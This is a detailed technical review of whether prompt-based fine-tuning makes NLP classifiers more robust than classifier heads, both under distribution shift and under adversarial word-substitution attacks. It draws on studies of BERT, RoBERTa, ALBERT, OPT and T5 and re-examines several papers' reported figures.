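Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base on SNLI, where it reached about 68% accuracy with either 192 examples and a prompt or 500 examples and a classifier head. Both models scored close to 50% on HANS. They conclude that the prompted model had learned the inference heuristics from less data. They may be right, since a model with 68% accuracy on a three-label task is no longer guessing on ordinary pairs, but only separate scores for the two halves of HANS could confirm it.

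Sample efficiency was also a poor predictor of robustness in their other experiments, which varied model size and the amount and source of pretraining data. BERT-large needed 10,000 MNLI examples to reach 79%, and BERT-base needed 50,000, yet the two did about equally well on SNLI. Across all 75 comparisons, including those with prompts, the more sample-efficient model was more robust in 28, equally robust in 32 and less robust in 15.

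### Is a zero-shot prompt more robust?

Liu and colleagues found that zero-shot models had no higher effective robustness than fine-tuned models on NLI, even though a zero-shot model has seen no training examples for the task and so should have learned none of a training set's quirks. When they used MNLI as the reference and SNLI as the new dataset, zero-shot BERT-base and the much larger zero-shot GPT-3 both fell on the same trend line as the fine-tuned models. In the averages of the 2023 revision, zero-shot models were on the line or below it. In image classification, by contrast, zero-shot CLIP has higher effective robustness than fine-tuned models.

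The result on HANS is the opposite. Zero-shot prompting scored significantly higher on HANS than models fine-tuned on SNLI, although its SNLI accuracy was only slightly better than chance. This is probably an advantage in effective robustness as well as in absolute accuracy. A model with an untrained classifier head guesses, so it scores about 50% on HANS, and the fine-tuned models were still near 50% after reaching 68% on SNLI. A zero-shot model that scores well above 50% on HANS is therefore above the fine-tuned models' trend both at chance accuracy on SNLI and at 68%.

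The two results are compatible because the tests differ in how much fine-tuning hurts. MNLI and SNLI have the same three labels, and most of what a model learns from one also works on the other. Fine-tuning therefore raises accuracy on both, so a zero-shot model is unlikely to score higher. On HANS, a rule that works on most SNLI pairs gives wrong answers on half the test set. Zero-shot prompting may therefore be more robust on a challenge set but not on a new dataset, even with the same model and prompt.

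A zero-shot model can look robust by relative drop simply because two datasets are about equally hard for it. In the LM-BFF experiments, RoBERTa-large's zero-shot scores on MNLI and SNLI differ by less than 3% in relative terms, but the model had been trained on neither dataset, so the small difference does not show that learning transfers from one to the other.

### Sentiment: the prompt is still ahead at 1,000 examples

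*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) mainly studies adversarial edits, but it also tests transfer between five sentiment datasets: SST-2, IMDb, Amazon Polarity, Movie Rationales and Rotten Tomatoes. Raman, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from each dataset and tested every model on all five, which gives 20 transfers to a different dataset.

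They compared a prompt with a classifier head and with LPFT ("linear probe, then fine-tune"). LPFT first trains a simple classifier on the frozen model's output and then fine-tunes everything, so the classifier no longer has random values when full fine-tuning begins.

Raman and colleagues report an average of 89.65% for the prompt, 2 points above the classifier head and 1.3 above LPFT. Those averages include the five cases where the training and test data come from the same dataset. Separating the two kinds of test gives a clearer picture:

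| RoBERTa, 1,000 examples | Same dataset (5 tests) | Different dataset (20 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| LPFT | 91.8 | 87.4 |
| Prompt | 91.6 | 89.2 |

Prompt-based fine-tuning beat the classifier head by 2.5 points on the transfers alone. The two differed by only 0.3 points in-distribution, so higher general accuracy explains little of this gap. The prompt did better in all 20 transfers, by 0.1 to 4.4 points. LPFT closed less than a third of the gap.

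Some of the transfers are very easy. The prompted model scored higher on SST-2 after training on Rotten Tomatoes (92.4%) than after training on SST-2 itself (91.3%). The table doesn't report variation between runs, which matters for gaps of a point or less. Raman and colleagues typically average predictions over several templates, while a classifier head makes only one. If they did so here, part of the gain could come from averaging.

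The result still seems to conflict with the BERT-base experiments, in which the advantage disappeared at 130 examples. The difference in pretrained model is a likely reason. In the LM-BFF experiments, a prompt helped RoBERTa-large much more than BERT-large, even on in-distribution data. The use of several templates and the choice of datasets may also contribute. The figures of 130 and 1,000 examples were measured on BERT-base, so they may not apply to other models.

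### Question answering: a larger gain that also fades

The most extensive evidence in favour of prompts comes from question answering, a task on which Liu and colleagues did not test prompts. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the in-distribution data and tested the models on 15 other datasets, including questions about news articles, film plots and medical papers.

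In this task, the equivalent of a classifier head is a span-prediction head, a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead trains the model to write the answer.

Models with a span-prediction head showed the same relationship between SQuAD scores and scores on other datasets whether they trained on a few SQuAD examples or on the full dataset. Models that trained on a few examples through a prompt did better on the other datasets than this relationship would predict. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, the two largest models in this group, exceeded the prediction by the most.

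As the number of SQuAD training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the two GPT models improved on SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. This resembles the BERT-base results, although effective robustness here is measured against the trend for fully fine-tuned models, not against a span-prediction head on the same GPT model.

The prompted models were all encoder-decoders, such as T5, or decoders, while many of the models with a span-prediction head were BERT-style encoders. Architecture made no difference to robustness among the models with that head, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The reason the two GPT models stood out is less clear, because they differ from the other prompted models in both size and architecture. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that models with better zero-shot ability generalize better after few-shot fine-tuning. This would also fit the weak results for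 BERT-base, which has little zero-shot ability for a prompt to preserve.

Zero-shot and in-context models were also above the trend, unlike in the NLI results. But the ranking again depends on the measure. On SQuAD, the best model was fully fine-tuned and scored more than 10 points higher than the best in-context model, but the two had similar scores on the other datasets. The in-context model therefore has higher effective robustness, even though it is no more accurate on unfamiliar data.

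Results on individual datasets also differed from the average. On new Wikipedia passages, nearly every model did about as well as on SQuAD, so no method could show much of an advantage. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with Google search results, few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning kept its advantage, but most zero-shot and in-context models lost theirs.

Training fewer weights did not produce the same benefit. Adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA, which all keep most or all of the pretrained weights fixed, were about as robust as training every weight, whether the model used a prompt or a span-prediction head.

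### What experiments with decoders add

Work since 2025 covers parts of this question for larger decoder models, but no experiment described here compares a prompt with a classifier head on transfer to new datasets.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, fine-tune decoders with up to 8 billion parameters to classify patents, either by adding a classifier head or by training the model to write the label after an instruction. When each patent had one label, the classifier head did better in their main comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The same was true when a patent could have several labels (p = 0.51).

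The better method varied with the model. On the single-label task, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.86 (F1) with a classifier head and 0.83 with an instruction, while Mistral 7B scored at most 0.83 with a classifier head and 0.85 with an instruction. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the instruction-trained versions had several times as many trainable weights. These in-distribution scores suggest that prompting no longer has the large lead it had when RoBERTa was trained on a handful of examples. Any remaining reason to prefer it would have to be better robustness.

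Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, report transfer results for prompted decoders but do not compare them with a classifier head. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models on 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, using LoRA and the existing language-model head, and tested them on seven other datasets. The table shows results for the largest models after training on MNLI. Chance is 50% throughout.

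| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail (science questions) | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| WNLI (pronoun reference) | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 |

OPT lost about two points from MNLI to SNLI but 30 from MNLI to HANS, so a test on SNLI alone would make it look almost perfectly robust. But challenge sets aren't always harder than ordinary new datasets. OLMo 2 did worse on SciTail, an ordinary dataset, than on the challenge sets HANS or PAWS. Its averages are uncertain, though, since its SNLI score has a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs.

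Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that does unusually well on one new dataset also does unusually well on another. At many points during training, they predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score and recorded how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. They correlated these differences between pairs of test sets and found no general pattern. The same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations consistently stronger.

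## Does prompt-based fine-tuning resist adversarial edits better than a classifier head?

When an attack searches for edits against each model separately, prompt-based fine-tuning resists them better than a classifier head. Raman and colleagues measured an average advantage of 8 points for RoBERTa-base. In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) instead used a fixed set of adversarial examples. LM-BFF lost 37% of its accuracy, while a classifier head trained on equally few examples lost about 24%. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the classifier head started with much lower accuracy and both models ended up at about 51%. The experiment also did not test a plain prompt on its own.

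### Attacking each model directly

Raman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the full training sets of SST-2, AG News, BoolQ, MRPC and DBPedia14, which has 14 topic classes. The prompted version is a single model that processes each input in four templates and averages the label words' logits across them.

They then ran four automated attacks on 1,000 test examples per task. TextFooler, TextBugger and BertAttack replace words with similar ones, and the fourth attack introduces misspellings. TextFooler ranks words by their importance to the prediction and tries substitutes for the most important ones. Each substitute must be the same part of speech, and a separate model must rate the edited text as close in meaning to the original. The word-substitution attacks could change at most 10% of the words, or 30% on AG News.

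An example counts as correct under attack only if the model classified the original correctly and the attack found no edit that changed the answer. Accuracy under attack can therefore fall well below chance. The table shows results averaged over the four attacks. "Hardened" models also received adversarial training.

| RoBERTa-base | Head, no attack | Prompt, no attack | Head, attacked | Prompt, attacked | Hardened head, attacked | Hardened prompt, attacked |
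|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 55.3 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| AG News | 94.5 | 94.3 | 65.2 | 72.1 | 68.3 | 78.2 |
| BoolQ | 80.6 | 82.0 | 39.4 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 59.5 |
| DBPedia14 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 87.0 |
| MRPC | 87.9 | 88.4 | 51.1 | 56.9 | 53.5 | 61.3 |

The reported 8-point gain is the average over the first three tasks. TextFooler was the strongest attack on all three, and the gain against it averages 10 points. The largest difference was on BoolQ, where the classifier head's accuracy fell to 28.2% and the prompted model's to 42.9%. The prompted model still lost nearly half of its original 82.0% accuracy.

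Since the two methods have almost the same accuracy without an attack, general ability can't explain the gap. Raman and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on subsets of BoolQ and AG News containing 0.05% to 10% of the data. When the two kinds had equal accuracy without an attack, the prompted models were again more accurate under attack. On AG News, a prompted model trained on 5% of the data was about as robust as a model with a classifier head trained on all of it.

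The advantage also appeared with other pretrained models. With BERT-base, it averaged 6 points over the same three tasks and four attacks. With GPT-2, the advantage on AG News was 3.8 points under TextFooler and 2.8 under TextBugger. On BoolQ it was larger (8.5 and 13.4 points), but the classifier head reached only 61.0% without an attack, compared with 72.5% for the prompt, so the comparison is less even.

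### How much comes from using several templates?

An edit that changes the prediction under one template may not change the average over four. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues trained models with one to four templates:

| RoBERTa-base | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.9 | 61.8 |
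| 1 template | 35.9 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 67.3 |
| 2 templates | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 67.8 |
| 3 templates | 40.8 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 66.2 |
| 4 templates | 42.9 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 68.7 |

On BoolQ under TextFooler, using all four templates instead of one accounts for 5.7 of the 14.7 points gained, or about 40%. This figure is based on the average single-template score of 37.2%; individual templates scored between 35.9% and 38.5%. The weakest template alone provides 7.7 points of the gain, so comparing against it makes the other three seem to contribute about half. On AG News, a single template provides two thirds of the gain under TextFooler and four fifths under TextBugger.

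These shares are approximate. In the main results, the four-template figure for BoolQ under TextBugger is 46.8%, three points below the figure in this table. Models with more templates also train on more wordings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of averaging at test time. A fairer baseline for the four-template model would be an average of several classifier heads.

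Expanding the set of label words to four per class, such as "true", "correct", "valid" and "accurate", also raised the four-template model's accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler to 46.1%.

All these attacks edit the input, not the template. Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* that a method based on discrete prompts, which are made of vocabulary tokens, was relatively robust to edits of NLI inputs but highly sensitive to shuffling or deleting the prompt's tokens.

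### Adversarial training adds to the gain

Adversarial training exposes a model to difficult inputs while it learns. Raman and colleagues used a one-step version that alters embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. For each training example, the method computes which small change to the embeddings would raise the loss most. It makes that change, leaving the template's words as they are, and trains the model to give the correct answer.

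This adversarial training raised the prompted model's accuracy under attack by another 6.4 points on average over SST-2, AG News and BoolQ, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. On BoolQ under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 52.2%. The classifier head gained 4.9 points on average from the same training, but was still less accurate under attack than the prompted model without it.

Raman and colleagues report that their prompted model, without adversarial training, also beats existing defences for classifier heads by 3.5 points. Against the best defence in each test, the average margin is 2.7 points. On SST-2 with misspellings, the margin is only 0.1 points.

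They estimate that training with prompts takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, while earlier adversarial training methods take five to ten times as much. The extra templates also slow predictions. Processing 2,000 film reviews took 23.3 seconds with a classifier head, 24.5 with one template and 35.7 with four.

### Some edits change the correct answer

An automated attack can change the correct answer. If an edit turns a "yes" question into a "no" question, a model that changes its answer is right, but the test counts it as wrong.

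Raman and colleagues showed machine learning graduate students 250 BoolQ items. Of these, 83 were unedited and 167 had been edited by TextFooler in successful attacks on the prompted model with adversarial training. The students agreed with the original label on 85% of the unedited items and 74% of the edited ones, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. They suspected tampering in 6% of the unedited items and 29% of the edited ones.

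If the whole 11-point fall came from edits that changed the answer, discounting those edits would raise the model's score under attack by only about 3 points, from 54.0% to 57%. The model scored 81.7% before the attack, so the attack succeeded on about 28% of all items, and 11% of those successes is about 3% of all items.

Raman and colleagues go further and conclude that the model may be more robust than its score suggests, because in 47% of cases the students could easily detect the edit or the original label no longer held. But a noticeable edit can still be fair, since people can understand a misspelled word. The students also disagreed with the label or suspected tampering on some unedited items, so part of the 47% isn't due to the edits. The study didn't include edits that fooled a classifier head, whose score may also understate its robustness. It therefore provides little evidence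 about the gap between the two methods.

### AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial examples

Nookala and colleagues tested their models on AdvGLUE, an existing adversarial test set, instead of attacking the models directly. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built this set from five GLUE tasks: SST-2, QQP, MNLI, RTE and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question).

Wang and colleagues applied 14 attack methods, including swapping in synonyms, introducing typos, changing sentence structure and adding irrelevant text such as a random web address. For most of the automatic edits, they trained BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models on the full GLUE data, then attacked each one. They kept an edited example only if all three misclassified it and the changes to the text stayed within set limits. Five people then labelled the example, and it stayed in the set if at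 least four agreed on the original label.

This process removed around 90% of the automatic examples. The automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples, often because an edit that fooled one model didn't fool the others. Wang and colleagues, and later Nookala and colleagues, therefore overstate the problem when they describe the discarded examples as invalid. People rejected roughly half or more of the remaining examples, which is still a high enough rate to suggest that scores under unfiltered attacks can make models look considerably less robust than they are.

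About 15% of AdvGLUE's 4,978 test examples come from collections that people wrote or generated from handwritten patterns. Some of these are new examples rather than edits of existing ones, such as the 193 ANLI pairs in the MNLI portion. AdvGLUE therefore measures a mixture of resistance to edits and ability on difficult new examples.

The scores also depend on how the examples were selected. Most of the automatic examples were chosen because they fooled classifiers trained on the full data, so such classifiers are almost bound to do badly on them. BERT-large averaged 33.7% on AdvGLUE, which is worse than guessing, so a model that has learned very little may score higher than a much better one.

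### Few-shot models on AdvGLUE

Nookala and colleagues trained ALBERT-xxlarge with K = 64 and compared four methods against a classifier head trained on the full data. Their "PET" averages four prompted models, each with its own template, and has no final classifier. Their "iPET" adds 500 unlabelled texts and three generations of training.

The averages below come from their accuracies on six test sets, counting the two MNLI test sets separately. Guessing would give an average of 44.4%. The last column gives a rough estimate of effective robustness by comparing each model with a straight line between the two classifier heads.

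| ALBERT-xxlarge | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Relative drop | Above-chance accuracy kept | Points above or below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head, full data | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3% | 31% | 0 |
| Classifier head, K = 64 | 66.7 | 50.9 | 23.6% | 29% | 0 |
| LM-BFF | 81.4 | 51.3 | 37.0% | 19% | −4.6 |
| PET | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2% | 37% | +2.3 |
| iPET | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1% | 37% | +2.4 |

Two of these drops differ slightly from the published ones, which are 23.1% for the few-shot head and 36.9% for LM-BFF. The published GLUE average for the few-shot head is 66.2%, but its six scores average 66.7%. Several published drops for individual tasks are also incorrect. For instance, the full-data head's drop on RTE should be 17.4%, not 15.7%. The corrections don't change the order of the average drops.

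The ranking depends heavily on the measure. The few-shot classifier head has by far the smallest relative drop but the lowest accuracy on AdvGLUE. On RTE, for example, it scored 56.9% on the ordinary test set and 53.3% on the adversarial one, a relative drop of only 6%, because it had barely learned the task and could hardly get worse. Once chance accuracy is subtracted, it keeps a slightly smaller share of its accuracy than the full-data head.

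LM-BFF does poorly on all three measures. It has the largest relative drop, keeps the least above-chance accuracy and falls below the line. Its comparison with full-data training is still close. Nookala and colleagues write that LM-BFF is less robust than full-data training on four of six tasks, but their accuracies give it a larger drop on only three (SST-2, QQP and RTE) and a smaller drop on QNLI and both MNLI sets.

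The adversarial scores for the full-data classifier head match those Wang and colleagues had published for ALBERT-xxlarge, to one decimal place on every task, so Nookala and colleagues probably reused them. They report no variation between runs for that row. The few-shot results vary widely between runs on some tasks, with standard deviations on adversarial QQP of 8.8 points for the classifier head and 9.9 for iPET.

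K = 64 also happens to be the worst setting for LM-BFF on the two tasks where Nookala and colleagues varied it:

| LM-BFF, relative drop | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 | K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39% | 41% | 42% | 38% | 33% |
| MNLI | 29% | 34% | 39% | 36% | 36% |

They conclude that more examples slightly reduce the drop. That holds for SST-2, but on MNLI the drop is larger at K = 256 than at K = 16. They also claim that larger models have smaller drops, which again holds for SST-2 but not for MNLI. Between the smallest and largest ALBERT, the drop fell from 60% to 42% on SST-2 but rose from 37% to 39% on MNLI.

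The choice of pretrained model made a clearer difference. With LM-BFF, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 93.5% on the ordinary SST-2 test set to 58.8% on the adversarial version, while BERT-large's fell from 89.8% to 29.9%.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Raman and colleagues | Nookala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | RoBERTa-base | ALBERT-xxlarge |
| Training data | Full datasets | 64 examples per class |
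| Adversarial test | New edits against each model | Fixed examples, mostly chosen for fooling BERT and RoBERTa classifiers |
| Prompted model | Four templates, one model | LM-BFF: one template plus demonstrations; PET: four templates, four models |
| Main measure | Accuracy under attack | Relative drop |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure. In the first study, the classifier head and the prompt have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so every measure gives the same ranking. In the second, LM-BFF is 15 points ahead of the few-shot head on GLUE, and this higher starting point makes its relative drop larger for the same adversarial accuracy. By absolute accuracy on AdvGLUE, every prompted method does at least as well on average as the few-shot head, and PET and iPET do 6 to 7 points better.

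The measure doesn't explain why LM-BFF gained 15 points on GLUE and almost nothing on AdvGLUE. Small training sets alone probably don't explain it either, because Raman and colleagues still found an advantage for prompts on subsets of AG News with as few as 60 examples.

The demonstrations are a more likely cause, since neither PET nor the models in the first study use them. An adversarial edit might make these solved examples less helpful, for instance by making the input resemble the wrong example. This is only a guess, because Nookala and colleagues didn't test LM-BFF without demonstrations.

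They attribute PET's better result to averaging over several prompts, which fits the template experiment on BoolQ. But averaging may not explain the difference, because LM-BFF also averages over different sets of demonstrations, and PET used different label words on some tasks and a quarter as many training steps. It is also unclear whether unlabelled text helps. iPET scored only 0.9 points higher than PET on AdvGLUE, and it trained on two samples of 64 examples per class, so it may have seen twice as many labelled examples as the other methods.

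In a direct attack, a model scores well if the search for a successful edit fails. Averaging over templates may make that search harder without making successful edits much rarer. A harder search is more likely to fail when queries are limited, and BertAttack could query the model only 100 times per example and the misspelling attack 300 times. A fixed test set involves no search, so being hard to search against doesn't improve a model's score.

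An experiment would separate most of these explanations if it trained one model with a single template and no demonstrations, then tested it both ways against a classifier head that is equally accurate on unedited text.

### Does the advantage survive in larger models?

The advantage may largely disappear above a billion parameters. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT decoders on IMDb film reviews, either with a classifier head or by training the model to write "positive" or "negative". Their attack uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace and with what.

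| OPT | Head, no attack | Prompt, no attack | Head, attacked | Prompt, attacked | Head, relative drop | Prompt, relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 90.7 | 86.2 | 62.2 | 66.4 | 31.5% | 23.0% |
| 350M | 91.5 | 85.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 27.4% | 19.2% |
| 1.3B | 93.2 | 92.3 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 18.2% | 18.6% |
| 2.7B | 93.7 | 92.0 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 17.8% | 16.8% |
| 6.7B | 94.2 | 94.1 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 17.6% | 16.4% |
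| 13B | 94.3 | 94.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 16.4% | 15.0% |

In the two smallest models, the prompted version was more accurate under attack, even though it was 4 to 6 points less accurate before the attack. From 1.3 billion parameters up, the prompted and classifier-head versions were within 1.4 points of each other. The table has no figures for variation between runs, so differences of that size may be noise.

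Even the gap in the small models may partly reflect the choice of attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that the most damaging direction is easier for the attack to find when the last layer has only a few outputs, as in a classifier head, than when it covers the whole vocabulary, as in the prompted model.

The pretrained model again mattered more than the output layer. Yang and colleagues also attacked T5 models that write the label as text. The attack changed 64% of the 3-billion-parameter T5 model's correct answers, compared with 17% for the prompted 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model.

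Yang and colleagues also compared T5 with Flan-T5, a version instruction-tuned on more than a thousand tasks, after fine-tuning both on IMDb. The attack succeeded more often against Flan-T5 at 60 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, but less often at 220 million. The 11-billion-parameter result is unreliable because the scores listed here for Flan-T5 appear elsewhere in the paper as those of plain T5. They suspect that tuning on datasets similar to IMDb made it easier for the attack to find influential words.

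Two papers from 2025 show that language models are still vulnerable to adversarial edits, but neither compares prompts with classifier heads. In one experiment in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 78% to 26%. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that edited inputs can mislead much larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on four classification tasks, and that the same edits often work on models the attack never queried.

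## Why would reusing the language-model head make a fine-tuned model more robust?

Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that a new output layer starts with random weights, and training it damages the pretrained features, the internal values that a model computes from its input. The other is that the model already learned to fill in words during pretraining, so fine-tuning it through a prompt requires a smaller change.

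The first explanation has better evidence, at least for adversarial edits. On BoolQ, a classifier head without its large random layer resists these edits about as well as a single prompt does, so part of the robustness attributed to prompts comes from avoiding that layer. Neither account explains the return of the lexical overlap heuristic, which happens without any random layer.

### How a badly fitting head distorts features

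Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the damage with a linear model. A matrix B turns the input x into features, and a head v turns the features into a prediction:

prediction = v · (Bx)

If the loss is the squared error, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the features by

change in B = 2η · (y − prediction) · v xᵀ

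A random head changes the features in random directions because of the factor v. The factor xᵀ limits these changes to input directions that appear in the training data. The features of inputs that point in other directions stay the same, but the head has adapted to the changed features.

A toy example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows the effect. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with b₁ and b₂ starting at 1, so it only needs to learn v = 2. In the training data, x₂ is always zero.

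| Training method | Final v | Final b₁ | Final b₂ | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | | | | 2 | 2 |
| Train the head only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Train everything, head starts at 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Train everything, head starts at 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Train the head, then everything | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When all the parameters train together in very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant. Starting from v = 0 and b₁ = 1, the model fits the training data once v reaches 1.25 and b₁ reaches 1.60. The training data doesn't change b₂, so the model's output for (0, 1) is too low.

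Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear models whose test data include directions missing from the training data. The error persists throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. In the example, v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never passes through 2. The result holds whether the head starts at zero or at random values, so the underlying problem is that the head doesn't fit the features.

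Kumar and colleagues' remedy is LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), which fits the head first. The head then needs little further change during fine-tuning, so the features receive only small gradients. Prompt-based fine-tuning might get a similar benefit without the separate first step, because the label words' weights in the language-model head already partly suit the task. Kumar and colleagues suggest the same idea for CLIP, whose final layer could start from its zero-shot classifier.

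They tested LPFT on image models, with six training sets and ten out-of-distribution test sets:

| Average accuracy | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LPFT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Measurements of the features only partly support the theory. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The out-of-distribution features moved less, as predicted, but only 11% less, whereas in the linear example the unseen direction doesn't move at all. LPFT moved both sets of features about a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning.

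The argument also requires good pretrained features and a large shift between the training and test data. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on the out-of-distribution animal photographs, while training only the head reached 66%. Full fine-tuning was also more accurate, by 92.3% to 82.7%, on a test set collected to resemble the training data closely. Adversarial edits change only a few words, so it isn't obvious that the theory should apply to them.

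### Taking the classifier head apart

Raman and colleagues tested the idea on adversarial edits by changing one part of RoBERTa-base's classifier head at a time. The standard head has two randomly initialized layers. A dense layer with about 590,000 weights mixes the 768 values at the front marker, and a projection with 768 weights per label, or 1,536 for BoolQ's two labels, produces the outputs.

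The variants in the table work as follows:

- "No dense layer" keeps only the random projection.
- "Label words at the front marker" uses the language-model head, but reads the scores of the label words at the front marker instead of at a gap.
- "LPFT" has no dense layer and fits the projection before full fine-tuning.
- "LPFT plus dense layer" puts the random dense layer back.

| RoBERTa-base, accuracy under attack | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger |
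|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full classifier head | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.9 | 61.8 |
| No dense layer | 37.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 65.2 |
| Label words at the front marker | 36.5 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 |
| LPFT | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 67.2 |
| LPFT plus dense layer | 33.9 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 64.5 |
| Prompt, one template | 35.9 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 67.3 |
| Prompt, four templates | 42.9 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 68.7 |

On BoolQ, removing the dense layer is enough to match prompting with a single template. The one-template row shows the weakest of the four templates, but their individual results under TextFooler average 37.2%, almost the same as the small random head (37.4%) and LPFT (37.5%). Only prompting with all four templates together does clearly better.

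Results on AG News are mostly similar. The three variants without a dense layer achieve 63–75% of the single prompt's gain under TextFooler and 62–98% under TextBugger. The single prompt still scores 0.1 to 2.1 points higher, but standard deviations over three runs are mostly between 1 and 3 points, so this advantage is uncertain.

Raman and colleagues write that dropping the dense layer, or reading label words at the front marker, makes the model about 8 points more robust on average. The gain is about 8 points on BoolQ, but the average over both datasets is about 6. They also report a gain of more than 10% for LPFT with a dense layer, but the average gain in their scores is 3.5 points.

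These results fit the general idea that random weights do harm better than they fit the linear theory. Kumar and colleagues analysed this kind of head, a single random projection, so fitting it before fine-tuning the rest of the model should have helped. Yet LPFT was no better than the small random head under TextFooler on either dataset, and its gains under TextBugger were 0.8 and 2.0 points. The large extra layer hurt robustness in these experiments, and the linear theory has no such layer.

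These variants also don't isolate the effect of batch size. Raman and colleagues used batches of 8 for prompted models and 32 for models with the standard head, so the prompted models received four times as many updates per pass through the data.

BERT-base's classifier head in these experiments has only a projection and no large random dense layer, so if that layer explained most of the prompt's advantage, the advantage should be smaller for BERT. With four templates, the prompt beat BERT's small head under TextFooler by 9.3 points on BoolQ and 8.8 on AG News, compared with 5.5 and 4.7 points over RoBERTa's small random head. Accuracy for BERT's head on BoolQ varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 4.4), but the AG News result is steadier. Something besides the dense layer must therefore contribute, whether it is the averaging over templates or the match with pretraining.

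### Does filling in a word help in itself?

Raman and colleagues argue that the match with pretraining matters too. Their main evidence is an experiment with a RoBERTa whose weights were random before fine-tuning. If the prompt helps because it resembles the pretraining task, it should not help a model that was never pretrained.

| Untrained RoBERTa | Prompt, one template | Classifier head |
|---|---|---|
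| BoolQ, no attack | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| BoolQ, TextFooler | 11.7 | 14.8 |
| BoolQ, TextBugger | 14.9 | 17.5 |
| AG News, no attack | 90.1 | 89.5 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| AG News, TextBugger | 20.6 | 19.4 |

The prompt's advantage vanished without pretraining. The AG News scores are more informative, because both models had learned that task well and still failed under attack. But feature distortion predicts the same outcome, since an untrained model has no useful features to distort. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the result is compatible with harm from random layers. The experiment therefore shows that the advantage depends on pretraining but doesn't explain why.

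Reading the label words at the front marker is a more direct test. RoBERTa's pretraining hides words in the text but never that marker, so the model was not trained to predict a word there. This variant keeps the language-model head but loses much of the match with pretraining. It still scored 36.5% on BoolQ under TextFooler, less than a point below the average single prompt. Predicting a hidden word therefore seems to add very little robustness on this task.

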